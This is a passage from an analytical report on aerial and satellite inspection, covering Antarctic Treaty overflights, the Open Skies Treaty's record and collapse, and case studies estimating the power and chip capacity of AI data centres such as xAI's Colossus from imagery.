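Australia's second flight was over Leningradskaya, a station that stands on a 300-metre rocky peak a few kilometres from the sea and had been unoccupied since 1991. The inspectors made about 20 low passes in 50 minutes, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Oates Land to inland*. Australia used both flights to look at abandoned stations that would have been hard to inspect in any other way, not to surprise working bases.

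Most of the effort of inspecting a remote station goes into getting there. The 2010 programme covered more than 12,000 kilometres. In 2020 the Australian team relied on American flights and Italian helicopters for the first part of its journey, and spent eight weeks in Antarctica to inspect six stations. Once a team has brought an aircraft and experts that far, landing takes little extra effort and gives them far more to report. The treaty guarantees them access on the ground, so they have no legal reason to stay in the air.

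Governments made much the same points when they compared their experience for the Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting's *Report of the Intersessional Contact Group on Inspections in Antarctica* (2017). France listed money, access to ships and aircraft, and qualified observers' time as obstacles to inspection. Norway thought the most interesting information was what inspectors found on site. Low cloud and storms can prevent a flight as easily as a landing, and a crew that finds a station under cloud may not have enough fuel to wait.

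The purpose of inspections has also changed. Since the treaty's environmental protocol came into force in 1998, inspectors have concentrated on things like waste, fuel storage and permits to enter protected areas. A photograph can show that a tank is rusting, but not that a permit is missing or a mechanic is untrained. For simpler tasks, such as checking whether a country has put up a new building, governments can use satellite images, so satellites have probably taken over some of the work that the treaty's negotiators expected aircraft to do.

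An aircraft that only passes over a station can arrive unannounced because it needs no help from the people below, but states have hardly used this advantage. Inspectors who intend to land usually warn the station, for safety and out of courtesy. Muntean's team gave about 36 hours' notice in 2020. Press and McGee recommend more aerial inspection with new airborne technology, partly to reach neglected stations and partly to help countries that have few ships and aircraft. Small drones would make the flying cheaper, but someone would still have to bring them within range.

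### Deterrence without a test

A right can deter violations even if states seldom use it. A government that built a secret base in Antarctica would have to keep it hidden from all 29 entitled countries for as long as it existed. The aerial right also means that a country cannot avoid observation of a station by leaving it empty and letting the runway deteriorate, as the 2010 flight demonstrated.

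The threat of inspection is weaker in remote areas. Bellingshausen has had an inspection about every four years on average, while Molodezhnaya went 27 years without one of any kind. A government with something to hide would choose a place like Molodezhnaya, or somewhere with no station at all. Other countries would then need a reason to send an aircraft there. The treaty's system of advance notice should help provide one, but reporting is incomplete. Only ten of the 29 countries filed an annual report in each of the ten years that Muntean examined. Hardly any country reported the military personnel and equipment it was sending, although the treaty requires this.

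No party has caught another hiding a base in Antarctica. Inspection may have deterred everyone, but the superpowers had little military use for the continent anyway, and we cannot tell from the record which explanation is right. Inspectors may also have missed something. Because there are no known cases of hidden bases, we cannot estimate how often inspectors would find one.

Inspections have also involved little searching. Thirty countries operate 76 stations in Antarctica, according to the Australian Antarctic Division's *Australia conducts Treaty inspection of Antarctic stations*, and inspectors normally choose from places they already know about. Both Australian flights went to stations that had been mapped for decades. An undeclared building might stand out on a nearly empty continent, but snow could also hide it. At China's Taishan camp in 2020, the Australian team found two diesel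 generators in a building under the snow. Snow covered the fuel system outside so completely that inspectors at the site could not see it.

Current suspicions mostly concern equipment at known stations. The Lowy Institute's *Antarctica, explained* includes an article arguing that Russia's Antarctic stations support its missiles and satellites. A ground station for satellite navigation can serve a research ship or a missile, and its antenna looks the same from the air either way. Inspectors on the ground can ask what the antenna is for, but they may have no way to check the answer.

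## Flight records of the Open Skies Treaty: what the flights achieved and why two powers left

Australia's two passes over empty Russian stations are the only formal aerial observations on record in Antarctica, whereas members of the Open Skies Treaty made about a hundred flights in a normal year. They flew more often because flights were the only way to use the treaty, which gave them no right to enter one another's buildings, and because many of them worried about a neighbour's army.

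### Who flew over whom

Russia made the first flight in August 2002 and the United States followed that December, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Open Skies Treaty at a Glance* (2021). The Nuclear Threat Initiative's chronology, *Treaty on Open Skies*, dates the 500th flight to 20 August 2008 and the 1,000th to 28 August 2013, a rate of about 100 a year. The total had reached 1,580 by the time Russia left in December 2021, according to the Russian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry statement on the withdrawal of the Russian Federation* (2021). Russia had made 646 of them (41 per cent) and received 449 (28 per cent).

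The treaty had 34 members but worked mainly as an arrangement between Russia and NATO. NATO members had agreed not to fly over one another. As Spitzer explains, they concentrated on Russia and Belarus, while Russia spread its 42 flights a year across the NATO countries. Only seven of Russia's flights in 2017 were over the United States. Ukraine made 12 flights that year, Sweden six and Finland two.

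Countries often shared an aircraft to save money. A shared flight used up one permitted flight for each country taking part but counted as only one flight over the observed country, which may help explain why Russia received fewer flights than it made. Even so, the United States flew over Russia about three times as often as Russia flew over the United States (Reif and Bugos, 2020, *Critics Question U.S. Open Skies Complaints*).

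Some flights produced useful military information. Members made more than 400 trial flights before the treaty took effect, and a few photographed military equipment that Moscow had moved east of the Urals, out of inspectors' reach. A former senior American official told Reif and Bugos that later flights had photographed long stretches of Russian railway, which a satellite could not easily capture in one pass. Analysts used the pictures to study how Russia might move troops and nuclear warheads. American crews also photographed the nuclear test site at Novaya Zemlya and places that inspectors were due to visit under nuclear treaties.

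In all these cases the observers already knew roughly where to look. The published record includes no flight that discovered a secret installation, though one may have, since members keep the images confidential.

### The flights over Ukraine

Russia seized Crimea in March 2014 and then backed separatists in eastern Ukraine. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that year that American aircraft made three survey flights over Crimea and eastern Ukraine in response. Any flight over Crimea probably took place early in the crisis. In May Russia invited other members to fly over the peninsula as part of missions over Russia, and they declined because accepting would have implied that Crimea was Russian. Observation flights therefore stopped covering the large naval base at Sevastopol.

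Russia also cancelled an American flight over Russian territory in April 2014. American officials said Russia wanted to limit what they could see of military activity near the Ukrainian border. After a missile brought down a Malaysian airliner over eastern Ukraine in July, American crews could not fly near the border on either side, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Broken Treaties Closing Skies*. Observers could still fly over most of Russia under the treaty, but not over the area that mattered most to Ukraine.

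On 25 November 2018, Russian forces seized three Ukrainian naval vessels near the Kerch Strait. Ukraine asked the United States to make an extraordinary flight, outside the annual quotas. The United States did so on 6 December and said the flight was meant to show its commitment to Ukraine. Observers thought the aircraft had probably stayed away from the contested areas, so the flight can't have gathered much information about Russian forces. But it let the United States show support quickly and lawfully without sending an armed aircraft.

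The treaty was of almost no use during the Russian troop buildup before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. By the spring of 2021, when the troops first gathered near the border, the United States had left the treaty and Russia's quarantine rules for foreign inspectors had made timely flights over Russia practically impossible. Russia left the treaty 68 days before the invasion.

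The Vienna Document, a separate agreement on military transparency, was still in force, and its record suggests what more flights might have achieved. Davis's *The Russia–Ukraine War and conventional arms control in Europe* reports that Russia accepted a Swiss inspection in May 2021 but declined a Latvian one in January 2022, reportedly citing Covid-19. Russia also stayed away from emergency meetings in February. Davis concludes that the Vienna Document helped draw attention to the build-up but could not reverse it or prevent the attack. Observation flights would probably have had the same limits. The United States already knew that roughly 190,000 troops surrounded Ukraine, and more photographs of them would not have changed Russia's decision.

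### Compliance disputes

The dispute over Georgia concerned the rule that flights must stay at least ten kilometres from borders with non-members. After its war with Georgia in August 2008, Russia recognised the breakaway Georgian regions of Abkhazia and South Ossetia as independent states. In May 2010 it rejected an American and Romanian flight plan that came within ten kilometres of Abkhazia. The other members regarded both regions as part of Georgia, a treaty member, so they thought the rule did not apply.

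The practical loss was small, since a panoramic camera at a sufficient height can photograph ground well beyond ten kilometres away. But Georgia saw the refusal as a claim on its territory, and on 4 April 2012 Georgia announced that it would no longer accept flights with Russian participation. According to Davis's *The withdrawal of the United States from the Treaty on Open Skies*, Russia offered in 2018 to lift its restriction if Georgia accepted Russian flights, but the two did not agree. Members had to approve the yearly distribution of flights unanimously. The dispute prevented them from doing so for 2018, so nobody made a regular quota flight that year.

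A more serious dispute over what aircraft could see concerned Kaliningrad, a heavily armed Russian region between Poland and Lithuania. In 2014 a Polish flight crossed back and forth over the region and, according to Moscow, disrupted its only international airport. On 10 June Russia limited observation flights there to 500 kilometres. Until then, crews flying from Kubinka could use as much of their 5,500-kilometre allowance over the region as they wished.

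Moscow claimed that Western crews could still photograph between 77 and 98 per cent of Kaliningrad in one flight. Camera specifications listed by Spitzer can be used to check this. The region covers 15,125 square kilometres, so a 500-kilometre flight would have to photograph a strip about 30 kilometres wide to cover all of it. From 10,800 metres, the American panoramic camera covered up to 23.2 kilometres:

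500 × 23.2 = 11,600 square kilometres, or 77 per cent of the region

From about 2,000 metres, where an aircraft might have to fly to get below the cloud, another American camera covered a strip only three kilometres wide:

500 × 3 = 1,500 square kilometres, or 10 per cent of the region

These figures ignore turns and overlaps, which would reduce the coverage. The lower end of Moscow's claim was possible on a clear day, but not under low cloud. Spitzer thinks that in favourable weather a crew could still have photographed most of the military sites whose locations it knew. The limit therefore hindered searches for unknown sites more than checks on known ones.

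The United States responded with its own restrictions in 2017. It shortened the distance that Russian crews could fly over Hawaii, the home of its Pacific Fleet, and stopped them from staying overnight at two air force bases. Reif and Bugos add that it restricted flights over the missile defence site at Fort Greely in Alaska. Russia then closed three airfields to American observation aircraft from 1 January 2018, as The Moscow Times (2017) had reported it would. According to Spitzer, Russian crews could still reach all American territory. But the Russian Foreign Ministry complained that they could observe only 2.7 per cent of Alaska in one flight.

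On 3 February 2016, ten weeks after shooting down a Russian bomber near the Syrian border, Turkey refused a Russian request to fly along that border and over airfields that housed NATO warplanes. The treaty lets a state restrict flights over a particular place only for safety, and Russia's defence ministry said that Turkey had given no explanation. If that is true, Turkey, a NATO member, broke the same rule that NATO accused Russia of breaking.

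Members did settle some disputes. Russia lifted its restrictions on flights over Chechnya, which four American senators later cited as proof that diplomacy could work. The United States took until 2016 to complete the paperwork that opened Guam and several other islands to Russian flights. In February 2020 Russia allowed an American, Estonian and Lithuanian crew to fly 505 kilometres over Kaliningrad. One American ambassador called that flight "very cooperative", but another official said the extra five kilometres showed that Russia treated its obligations as optional.

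Russia had also refused to let a joint American and Canadian flight observe a military exercise in September 2019. It cited flight safety and said that the United States had turned down another time slot. Davis notes that even the State Department acknowledged that the treaty's rules were somewhat ambiguous, and that the department's unclassified reports did not formally find Russia in violation until 2018. By then Russia had been limiting flights near Abkhazia for eight years and over Kaliningrad for four. The Trump administration judged these restrictions more harshly than its predecessors had.

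### Russia's digital cameras

The treaty's members agreed to replace film with digital cameras, and Russia was the first to do so. In 2013 it presented a system of 40 small cameras built with consumer lenses and sensor chips. The United States delayed signing the system's certificate for eight months because some US agencies suspected that the cameras would collect too much information. Russia first used the system on an observation flight in July 2014.

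The argument became public in February 2016, when Russia asked to use digital cameras over the United States. Admiral Cecil Haney, who commanded American nuclear forces, and General Vincent Stewart, the head of military intelligence, objected. Stewart told Congress that Russia could gather valuable information about bases, ports and other infrastructure, partly by processing the images afterwards. The chairmen of three House committees urged President Obama to refuse, but his administration approved the flights on 28 June.

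The objection had some technical merit. At the same 30-centimetre limit on ground resolution, a digital image shows no finer detail than film, but it may be in colour and an analyst can process it more easily. The Russian system also had near-infrared cameras, which can reveal vehicles hidden under cut branches because dying leaves reflect less near-infrared light than living ones. But the treaty allowed all of this, and the observed country received a copy of every image. Its inspectors also checked the aircraft's height during the flight, helped supervise the processing and confirmed that the observing country had erased the raw data.

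The United States could have bought similar cameras. The Stimson Center, a Washington research organisation, argued at the time that the Pentagon had "dropped the ball". A 2012 presidential directive ordered an upgrade, but the Pentagon did not ask companies for bids until 2015. Russia's advantage therefore came from American delay, not from breaking the rules. But the suspicion persisted. In September 2018, Russia presented a new aircraft with these cameras for inspection. Every other country at the inspection signed the certificate on 11 September, but the United States waited until 26 September and did not explain why.

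### The American withdrawal

On 21 May 2020 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo announced that the United States would leave the treaty. He cited Russia's limits on flights over Kaliningrad and near Georgia, and its refusal of a flight in 2019. He also alleged that Moscow appeared to use the images to plan missile strikes on critical infrastructure in America and Europe. Other officials argued that the treaty's technology was out of date. A law passed five months earlier required the administration to warn Congress 120 days before giving notice of withdrawal. The administration did not do so, and the Arms Control Association's *Open Skies Treaty Pullout An Irresponsible National Security Misstep* objected. The withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020.

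Marshall Billingslea, the president's envoy for arms control, defended the decision by saying, "You can download commercial imagery today in a matter of seconds." This was largely right for the United States, which also had its own reconnaissance satellites. Senator Bob Corker had made a similar point during the year without flights. "We can live without that data," he said, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reverses Course on Open Skies Treaty*, but he added that the lost flights hurt the other members, which lacked the same alternatives.

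Prices at the time support Corker. In 2019 Germany paid about €50,000, excluding its team's salaries, to rent a Swedish aircraft for one observation flight. A crew could photograph 30 to 50 military sites on such a flight, for roughly €1,000 to €1,700 each. A detailed satellite image at short notice could cost several thousand dollars. A flight was therefore cheaper than satellite images for a government that wanted to see many sites at once, but not for one interested in a single building.

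Aircraft could also fly under cloud, and a thermal camera on an aircraft could show much more detail than one in orbit. Landsat, a series of American civilian satellites, recorded heat at a resolution of 60 metres, whereas Germany expected 90 to 130 centimetres from the thermal cameras on its new observation aircraft. But Graef's *The withdrawal of Russia from the Treaty on Open Skies* reports that members had not agreed on how to test modern thermal cameras and were still using only optical and video cameras in 2021. Two decades of flights therefore provide no evidence of how well a thermal camera would work under such a treaty.

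Pompeo's allegation about targeting repeated the Soviet objection of 1955. The allegation is plausible, because aerial photographs of a power station can help someone plan an attack on it, but the administration published no evidence. Christopher Ford, the State Department official responsible for arms control, declined to give details and conceded that the practice was "not a violation per se". Vice Admiral Terry Benedict, who had run the navy's nuclear missile programmes, told Congress in 2016 that the flights gave Russia "only incremental value" beyond its other sources.

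Critics also thought the administration was contradicting itself by calling the flights obsolete while claiming they gave Russia intelligence it could not get elsewhere. Both claims could be true if Russian satellites were much worse than American ones. But Billingslea himself argued that commercial images were easy to obtain, and if so, Russia could still have seen power stations and ports without the flights.

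Supporters of the treaty said that smaller allies would suffer most. Most members had little or no access to reconnaissance satellites, and the flights gave them pictures that did not depend on the United States sharing intelligence. Many, including the Baltic states, had no observation aircraft, so they had to rent one or join another country's flight. The United States offered to give its allies more satellite images. Pranay Vaddi, a former State Department official, warned that officials would need time to remove sensitive details first, and that opponents would dismiss commercial pictures as "unofficial, doctored, biased".

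Open Skies images were harder to dismiss because both countries had supervised the camera and the processing. Some supporters also valued them because governments could show them openly, unlike pictures from spy satellites. But the treaty allowed governments to show the images only to other members. A diplomat could confront Russia with an image in Vienna but could not release it to the public. In February 2022, when governments wanted the world to see Russian troops in Belarus, newspapers published commercial satellite photographs.

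The record only partly supports the remaining argument, that a government sent a signal by accepting a flight. Ukraine and the United States used the flight of December 2018 as a signal, and Russia probably meant its concession over Kaliningrad in 2020 as one. Refusals could be informative too, since Russia's cancellation in April 2014 suggested that it had something to hide near Ukraine. But Russia kept accepting most flights while its forces fought in eastern Ukraine, so its consent was not reliable evidence of peaceful intentions.

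### The Russian withdrawal

After the United States left the treaty, Russia could still photograph American forces in Europe, but American crews could no longer fly over Russia. A group of retired European commanders and defence ministers had warned Washington about this in May 2020.

Russia was more concerned that NATO members would pass their pictures to the United States. In November 2020 it demanded written promises that they would not share them and that Russian aircraft could still fly over American bases in Europe. On 22 December it gave the other members until 1 January to make these promises in legally binding form. Sixteen European states rejected the ultimatum but offered to keep talking, and on 15 January 2021 Russia announced that it would begin to withdraw.

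Russia's complaint was reasonable in substance. The treaty restricted the images to its members, but most of them had close military ties to the United States, which had left the treaty, and Russia could not check what they passed on. Russia's deadline was much harder to defend. It had already submitted its proposal for the treaty's commission to discuss on 25 January, and then demanded an answer more than three weeks before that meeting.

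Russian officials said for several months that they might reconsider if the United States came back. As a candidate, Joe Biden had condemned the American withdrawal, but rejoining would have required the approval of two-thirds of the Senate. In March 2021 his State Department told allies that returning while Russia was violating the treaty would send the "wrong message". It told Moscow on 27 May that the United States would stay out. Vladimir Putin signed the withdrawal law on 7 June, and Russia left on 18 December. Its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, had called this chapter "closed forever", according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Officially Leaves Open Skies Treaty*.

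### The treaty in 2026

The American and Russian departures left 32 members and reduced the area open to observation by about 80 per cent. Since Finland and Sweden joined NATO, 28 of the 32 have been NATO members, which do not make quota flights over one another. The other four are Belarus, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia and Ukraine. Belarus had relied on Russian aircraft and neither made nor accepted flights in 2022. The war has closed Ukraine's airspace.

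Bosnia and Herzegovina has become a regular destination for Open Skies flights. In July 2025 a team from Spain, Portugal, the Benelux countries and Romania flew over it in a Romanian aircraft, according to the Spanish Defence Staff's *The Spanish Verification Unit Participates in an ‘Open Skies’ Observation Flight* (2025). Only two other observation aircraft were then in service, one German and one Turkish, and the Turkish one still used film. The Bosnian defence ministry announced another flight for 15 to 19 June 2026, according to FENA's *Bosnia and Herzegovina to host international Open Skies observation flight* (2026). Members also held their fifth review conference in Vienna in autumn 2025. The flights keep crews trained and procedures in use, but they give NATO no information about the Russian forces that most members joined the treaty to observe.

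Most proposals to revive the treaty would use it for a different purpose. Graef describes suggestions for environmental monitoring and disaster relief, with new sensors to sample the air or measure radiation. Germany did something similar in July 2021, when it used its new observation aircraft to photograph floods in the west of the country. The European Leadership Network's *Open Skies in the Arctic* (2021) explored flights over the far north, where Russia's participation would be essential. Spitzer suggested flights at the request of the OSCE, the European security organisation. The treaty already provides for such flights in a crisis, if the country being overflown consents, but by 2019 its members had not worked out how to run them.

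The expiry of New START in February 2026 removed another part of the system, since a protocol to that treaty had included Open Skies aircraft among its monitoring tools. The expiry also ended the treaty's ban on interfering with national technical means, so Billingslea's case for relying on satellites now depends more on each country's restraint.

### Hungary and Romania, and the UN in Iraq

Two other arrangements from 1991 show how much depends on which countries take part and whether they have a choice. Hungary and Romania signed an open skies agreement in May 1991, while the larger negotiations were stalled. They distrusted each other, largely because of disputes over the Hungarian minority in Romania. Each could fly over the other four times a year, with officials from both countries aboard, and both got copies of the pictures. They reached the agreement quickly because only two countries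 had to sign it, and no third country could block the flights as Georgia did in 2018.

The flights over Iraq were meant to check that it was disarming, not to provide mutual reassurance. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles. In August 1991 it demanded that Iraq let UN inspectors fly anywhere in the country. The United States lent the inspectors a U-2 with American pilots. Iraq could not lawfully refuse the flights and had no right to make any in return. Iraq threatened to shoot the aircraft down in 1997, and the flights stopped in December 1998, when the inspectors left shortly before American and British air strikes.

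UN analysts used the U-2's photographs to choose sites and to prepare inspectors for the buildings they would find. Helicopters then gave the teams a closer view, and inspectors on the ground could take samples, examine documents and question staff. Even with all these methods, inspectors could miss a building's purpose. When they visited the Al Hakam plant in 1991, Iraq told them that the plant made animal feed. Four years later, after inspectors had traced large imports of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, Iraq admitted that it had produced anthrax there.

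## Case studies of known AI data centres seen from above

Analysts who study known AI data centres have an easier task than the UN inspectors at Al Hakam, because the company has usually announced the site's location and purpose. They can concentrate on how far construction has got, how much electricity the site can use and roughly how many chips it might hold.

### What a camera can record

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) report *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) examined two sites whose locations were public, one in the United Arab Emirates and one in Memphis, Tennessee. Its guide to visible features covers only sites with a capacity of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. Smaller data centres can occupy ordinary commercial buildings with nothing distinctive outside.

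From above, a data hall looks like a warehouse, since both are very large buildings with flat, usually pale roofs. Analysts tell them apart by looking for lorries and loading bays along the edges of a warehouse, and for electrical and cooling equipment around a data hall. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains the research group's public database of AI data centres, identifies a modern site by its combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation.

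| Feature | Appearance from above | Pixel size needed | Common difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared land and building outlines | Bare earth, then roads, foundations and roofs | 10 m | Other large building sites look similar |
| Data hall | The largest building, with a flat, pale roof | 50 cm | Resembles a warehouse |
| Substation | A grey slab with transformers, steel frames and cables | 50 cm | May be indoors, or may serve a neighbour |
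| Gas turbines | Large units in rows, with round exhaust stacks | 50 cm | The power plant may be far from the site |
| Backup generators | Thin rectangles in rows beside the hall, without fans | 50 cm | Few distinctive marks |
| Cooling towers | Blocks with round fans several feet across | 50 cm | Resemble some other cooling units |
| Air-cooled chillers | Container-like boxes with a grid of small fans | 50 cm for the boxes; 30 cm or finer for the fans | Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors |

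Anyone can get images this detailed. Satellite companies charge from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, and the European Space Agency gives away its ten-metre Sentinel-2 images. An Open Skies aircraft, limited to 30-centimetre resolution, could also have recorded nearly everything in the table, with only the chiller fans at the edge of what the treaty allowed.

### Construction at Ajman

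In October 2024 Khazna Data Centers, a large builder of data centres in the Middle East, announced a site in Ajman with 20 halls of 5 megawatts each. On 15 October it said it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the previous day shows the outline of the site and a dark strip of disturbed earth, so the statement was accurate. A sharper image from a month later shows that the strip was the start of a road.

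On 21 April 2025 Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, with large stretches of bare ground at the eastern end, and FAS concludes that the builders could not have finished the steel by the time of the announcement. The eighteen-day gap leaves a little doubt, but later images remove most of it. In late May and June the builders were still covering the foundation layer with what looks like concrete, and on 22 August part of the eastern end had no steel at all. FAS allows that Khazna may have meant something unusual by "steel structures", but it is hard to think of a meaning that fits a building with unfinished foundations.

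Khazna first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, then said in April that the initial phase would finish in December 2026. Data centres usually take 18 to 30 months from plan to operation, so the first date was optimistic even before the images showed the delay. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* later took account of the delay in forecasting when a much larger Emirati site would open.

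The Ajman case is good evidence that outsiders can follow construction, because the changes are large and take months. But Khazna was exaggerating its progress at a site it wanted people to know about. A state breaking a limit on data centres would want to appear to have built less than it had, and could choose a location and design that helped it do so.

### The flights over Memphis

In June 2024 the Greater Memphis Chamber announced that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would build a supercomputer in the city. xAI named it Colossus. The Southern Environmental Law Center, an environmental group that later commissioned flights over the site, describes what followed in *Inside Memphis' fight against xAI*. Residents were the first to notice rows of gas turbines at the site. In August the law center asked the county health department for any turbine permits, and the department found none. In January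 2025 xAI applied for permission to run 15 turbines.

The law center then arranged a flight with SouthWings, an organisation that flies environmental groups in small aircraft. Photographs from 31 March 2025 showed 35 turbines. The law center published its findings on 9 April and calculated that the turbines could generate a combined 421 megawatts, according to Oil & Gas Watch's *Natural gas power grab for Musk AI data center in Memphis*. Reuters could not independently verify the allegations at the time, and Sriram reported in *Gas guzzler* that neither xAI nor the regulators had immediately responded to its questions.

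Paul Young, the mayor of Memphis, said that only 15 of the 35 turbines were running. The first photographs could not show whether he was right, because a turbine can look the same whether or not it is running. The law center therefore commissioned a second flight with a thermal camera, and by 24 April it had results showing that at least 33 turbines were hot. In one image, which the Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) republished a year later, the turbines appear as red flares along two sides of a grey building.

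The company's side did not dispute the number, so the disagreement moved from what was on the site to what the law required. At a webinar that the software developer Simon Willison quoted on his blog, a speaker defending the project said that xAI needed no air permits for the 35 turbines because temporary sources could stay for up to 364 days.

Some accounts confuse these two questions. FAS and Data Center Dynamics' *xAI doubles number of onsite gas turbines at Memphis data center* both treat 15 as the number of turbines xAI already had permission to install. xAI had only applied for a permit, which the health department did not approve until 2 July 2025. The turbine count from the photographs was correct, but these accounts compared it with a limit that did not yet exist.

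Later images let outsiders follow the removal of the extra turbines. On 17 June the law center warned xAI that the NAACP, the civil rights organisation, intended to sue. The law center says xAI then removed every unpermitted turbine. If so, it had not finished by 1 July, when thermal images showed 24 turbines still on the site, according to Ars Technica's *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*. A satellite image from 19 October showed 12. FAS reasonably concludes that xAI was keeping to the permitted number, although the image cannot show whether the turbines met the permit's pollution standards.

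The flights differed from treaty observation because the American government controls the airspace over Memphis, so nobody needed xAI's consent or had to warn the company. Even with the notice that the Open Skies Treaty requires, xAI could hardly have removed 35 turbines in time, so the first flight would probably have produced the same result. But xAI could have switched some off before the second flight if it was willing to lose their electricity for a few hours.

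The thermal flight also showed that a heat camera on an aircraft can distinguish running generators from idle ones at an AI site, a kind of evidence the Open Skies Treaty never produced. The generators stood outdoors, however, and the camera did not measure how hard the chips indoors were working.

### What regulators and courts did

The law center appealed against the county's decisions. The local air pollution board heard arguments for seven hours on 15 December 2025 and then dismissed the appeals as moot. On 9 January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stated in a revision of its turbine rules that even portable and temporary turbines need permits.

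By then xAI had set up a similar power plant across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, where an affiliate had bought a former power station to supply a second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2. Mississippi's regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines would be exempt from permits because they sat on trailers and would stay for less than a year. In November residents began to complain about the noise. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reported that journalists then flew a drone with a thermal camera near the plant and found more than a dozen unpermitted turbines running. They recorded the footage in late January 2026, nearly two weeks after the EPA's statement, according to Floodlight's *We caught Elon Musk's AI company flouting EPA rules*.

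Mississippi approved a permit for 41 turbines on 10 March. The NAACP sued xAI and its affiliate on 14 April, alleging that they had installed at least 27 turbines without permits in 2025. That month the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee complained in *xAI operated dozens of unpermitted gas turbines in vulnerable communities* that the EPA had still taken no action. Kanu and Wittenberg (2026) reported in *Musk's xAI data center continues permitless gas expansion, NAACP says* that the plaintiffs had counted at least 57 turbines by June.

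The Justice Department tried to stop the case. Judge Debra Brown let the federal government take part but ruled that it could not end the suit on its own authority (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). On 30 October 2026 she also refused xAI's request to dismiss it. She accepted that Mississippi had told xAI about the exemption, but held that the court did not have to follow the state's view and that the turbines were not "mobile sources" (Stan, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, 2026). She did not decide whether xAI had broken the law (Bot Mutiny, *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit*, 2026).

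Two flights in less than a month established how many turbines were in Memphis and how many were running. Nineteen months after the first flight, courts were still deciding what the law required for xAI's turbines in Southaven. The publicity probably helped get the extra turbines in Memphis removed, but it did not deter the company from running more without permits a few miles away. This suggests that states making an agreement should settle in advance exactly what counts towards a limit, including equipment that a company calls temporary.

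An aircraft that photographed only the Colossus 2 building would have missed its power plant in Southaven, which is in another state. Privately owned AI data centres may also have military importance. In October xAI told an appeals court that the American military relied on its Grok model "for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict", according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026). A government could cite such use to argue that foreign aircraft should stay away.

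### From cooling equipment to electricity

The size of a data centre's cooling plant indicates how much power the site can use. Epoch AI works from images to electricity in four steps:

1. An analyst identifies the type of cooling equipment, counts the units and measures features such as the number and width of the fans.
2. A statistical model, which Epoch AI built from the specifications of hundreds of products, estimates how much heat each unit can remove.
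3. The analyst calculates the power of the computing equipment, or IT power: capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead. The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies.
4. Multiplying IT power by a ratio called peak power usage effectiveness gives the power of the whole facility. Epoch AI normally uses 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, which run very efficient buildings, and 1.4 for others.

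Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, provides a check on the second step. Images of one building show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, from which the model estimates a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gives the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By the industry's usual conversion, three gallons per minute correspond to one cooling tower ton, or 4,396 watts:

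144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 = about 212 million watts, or 212 megawatts

The two figures differ by less than one per cent. Epoch AI found a similarly close match in the only other case where it knew the true cooling capacity. Where it had some other reference figure, such as an estimate based on the number of chips, the model's result was between 77 and 118 per cent of that figure. These results somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data. Epoch AI expects its estimate of a site's IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure four times out of five. Product specifications suggest that errors in cooling capacity could reach a factor of two.

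Misidentifying the equipment can cause a larger error. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and calculated a power use of 1.5 gigawatts. Epoch AI noticed the mistake because no building of that size could plausibly use so much power, but a doubled figure for an ordinary site might have looked believable.

Colossus has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers. FAS reports that Epoch AI's estimates for the site range from about 200 to 500 megawatts, and considers this consistent with the published capacity of 300 megawatts. But the top of the range is about two and a half times the bottom, so the agreement is only a weak check on the estimates. The published capacity also matches the grid supply that xAI had requested from the local utility, and the site's gas turbines could have supplied power beyond that. FAS is not entirely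 independent, because the report's author had helped Epoch AI annotate its satellite images.

Substations offer another way to estimate power. The utility had said publicly that one new substation at Colossus would supply 150 megawatts. FAS identified another of about the same size and inferred that it would supply a similar amount, which agreed with the utility's announcement of a further 150 megawatts. This method gave a much narrower range than the cooling equipment did, but it depended on the utility having published the first figure.

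### From electricity to chips

To turn power into a number of chips, an analyst has to know how much electricity each one needs. An H100 uses up to 700 watts. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which explains the group's earlier work on chip clusters, multiplies a chip's power by 1.82 to include the rest of the server and networking equipment. Specialised AI facilities used a further 14 per cent on average in 2023 for cooling and other needs:

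700 × 1.82 × 1.14 = about 1,450 watts per chip

If Colossus contained only H100s, the estimates would convert as follows:

| Facility power | Number of H100s |
|---|---|
| 200 MW, the low estimate | 138,000 |
| 300 MW, the published figure | 207,000 |
| 500 MW, the high estimate | 344,000 |

The published power figure gives almost exactly the 200,000 chips that FAS attributes to the site. With the cooling equipment alone, the highest estimate is two and a half times the lowest. This ratio is the same for chips and megawatts because the calculation divides every power figure by the same amount. The conversion also adds some error. The common rule of thumb of one kilowatt per H100 would put the range at 200,000 to 500,000 chips.

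A mistake about the type of chip could matter as much as a mistake about the cooling. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that the Nebraska site has 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents. By the third quarter of 2028, Epoch AI expects 395 megawatts and 904,000 H100-equivalents. Each megawatt would then support about 2,290 H100-equivalents, up from 840, because newer chips do far more work with the same electricity.

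An analyst who knew a site's exact power, but could not tell which of these two chip mixes it held, could therefore be wrong about its computing capacity by a factor of 2.7. If the power range were also as wide as the one for Colossus, the highest estimate of capacity would be almost seven times the lowest.

### What stays invisible

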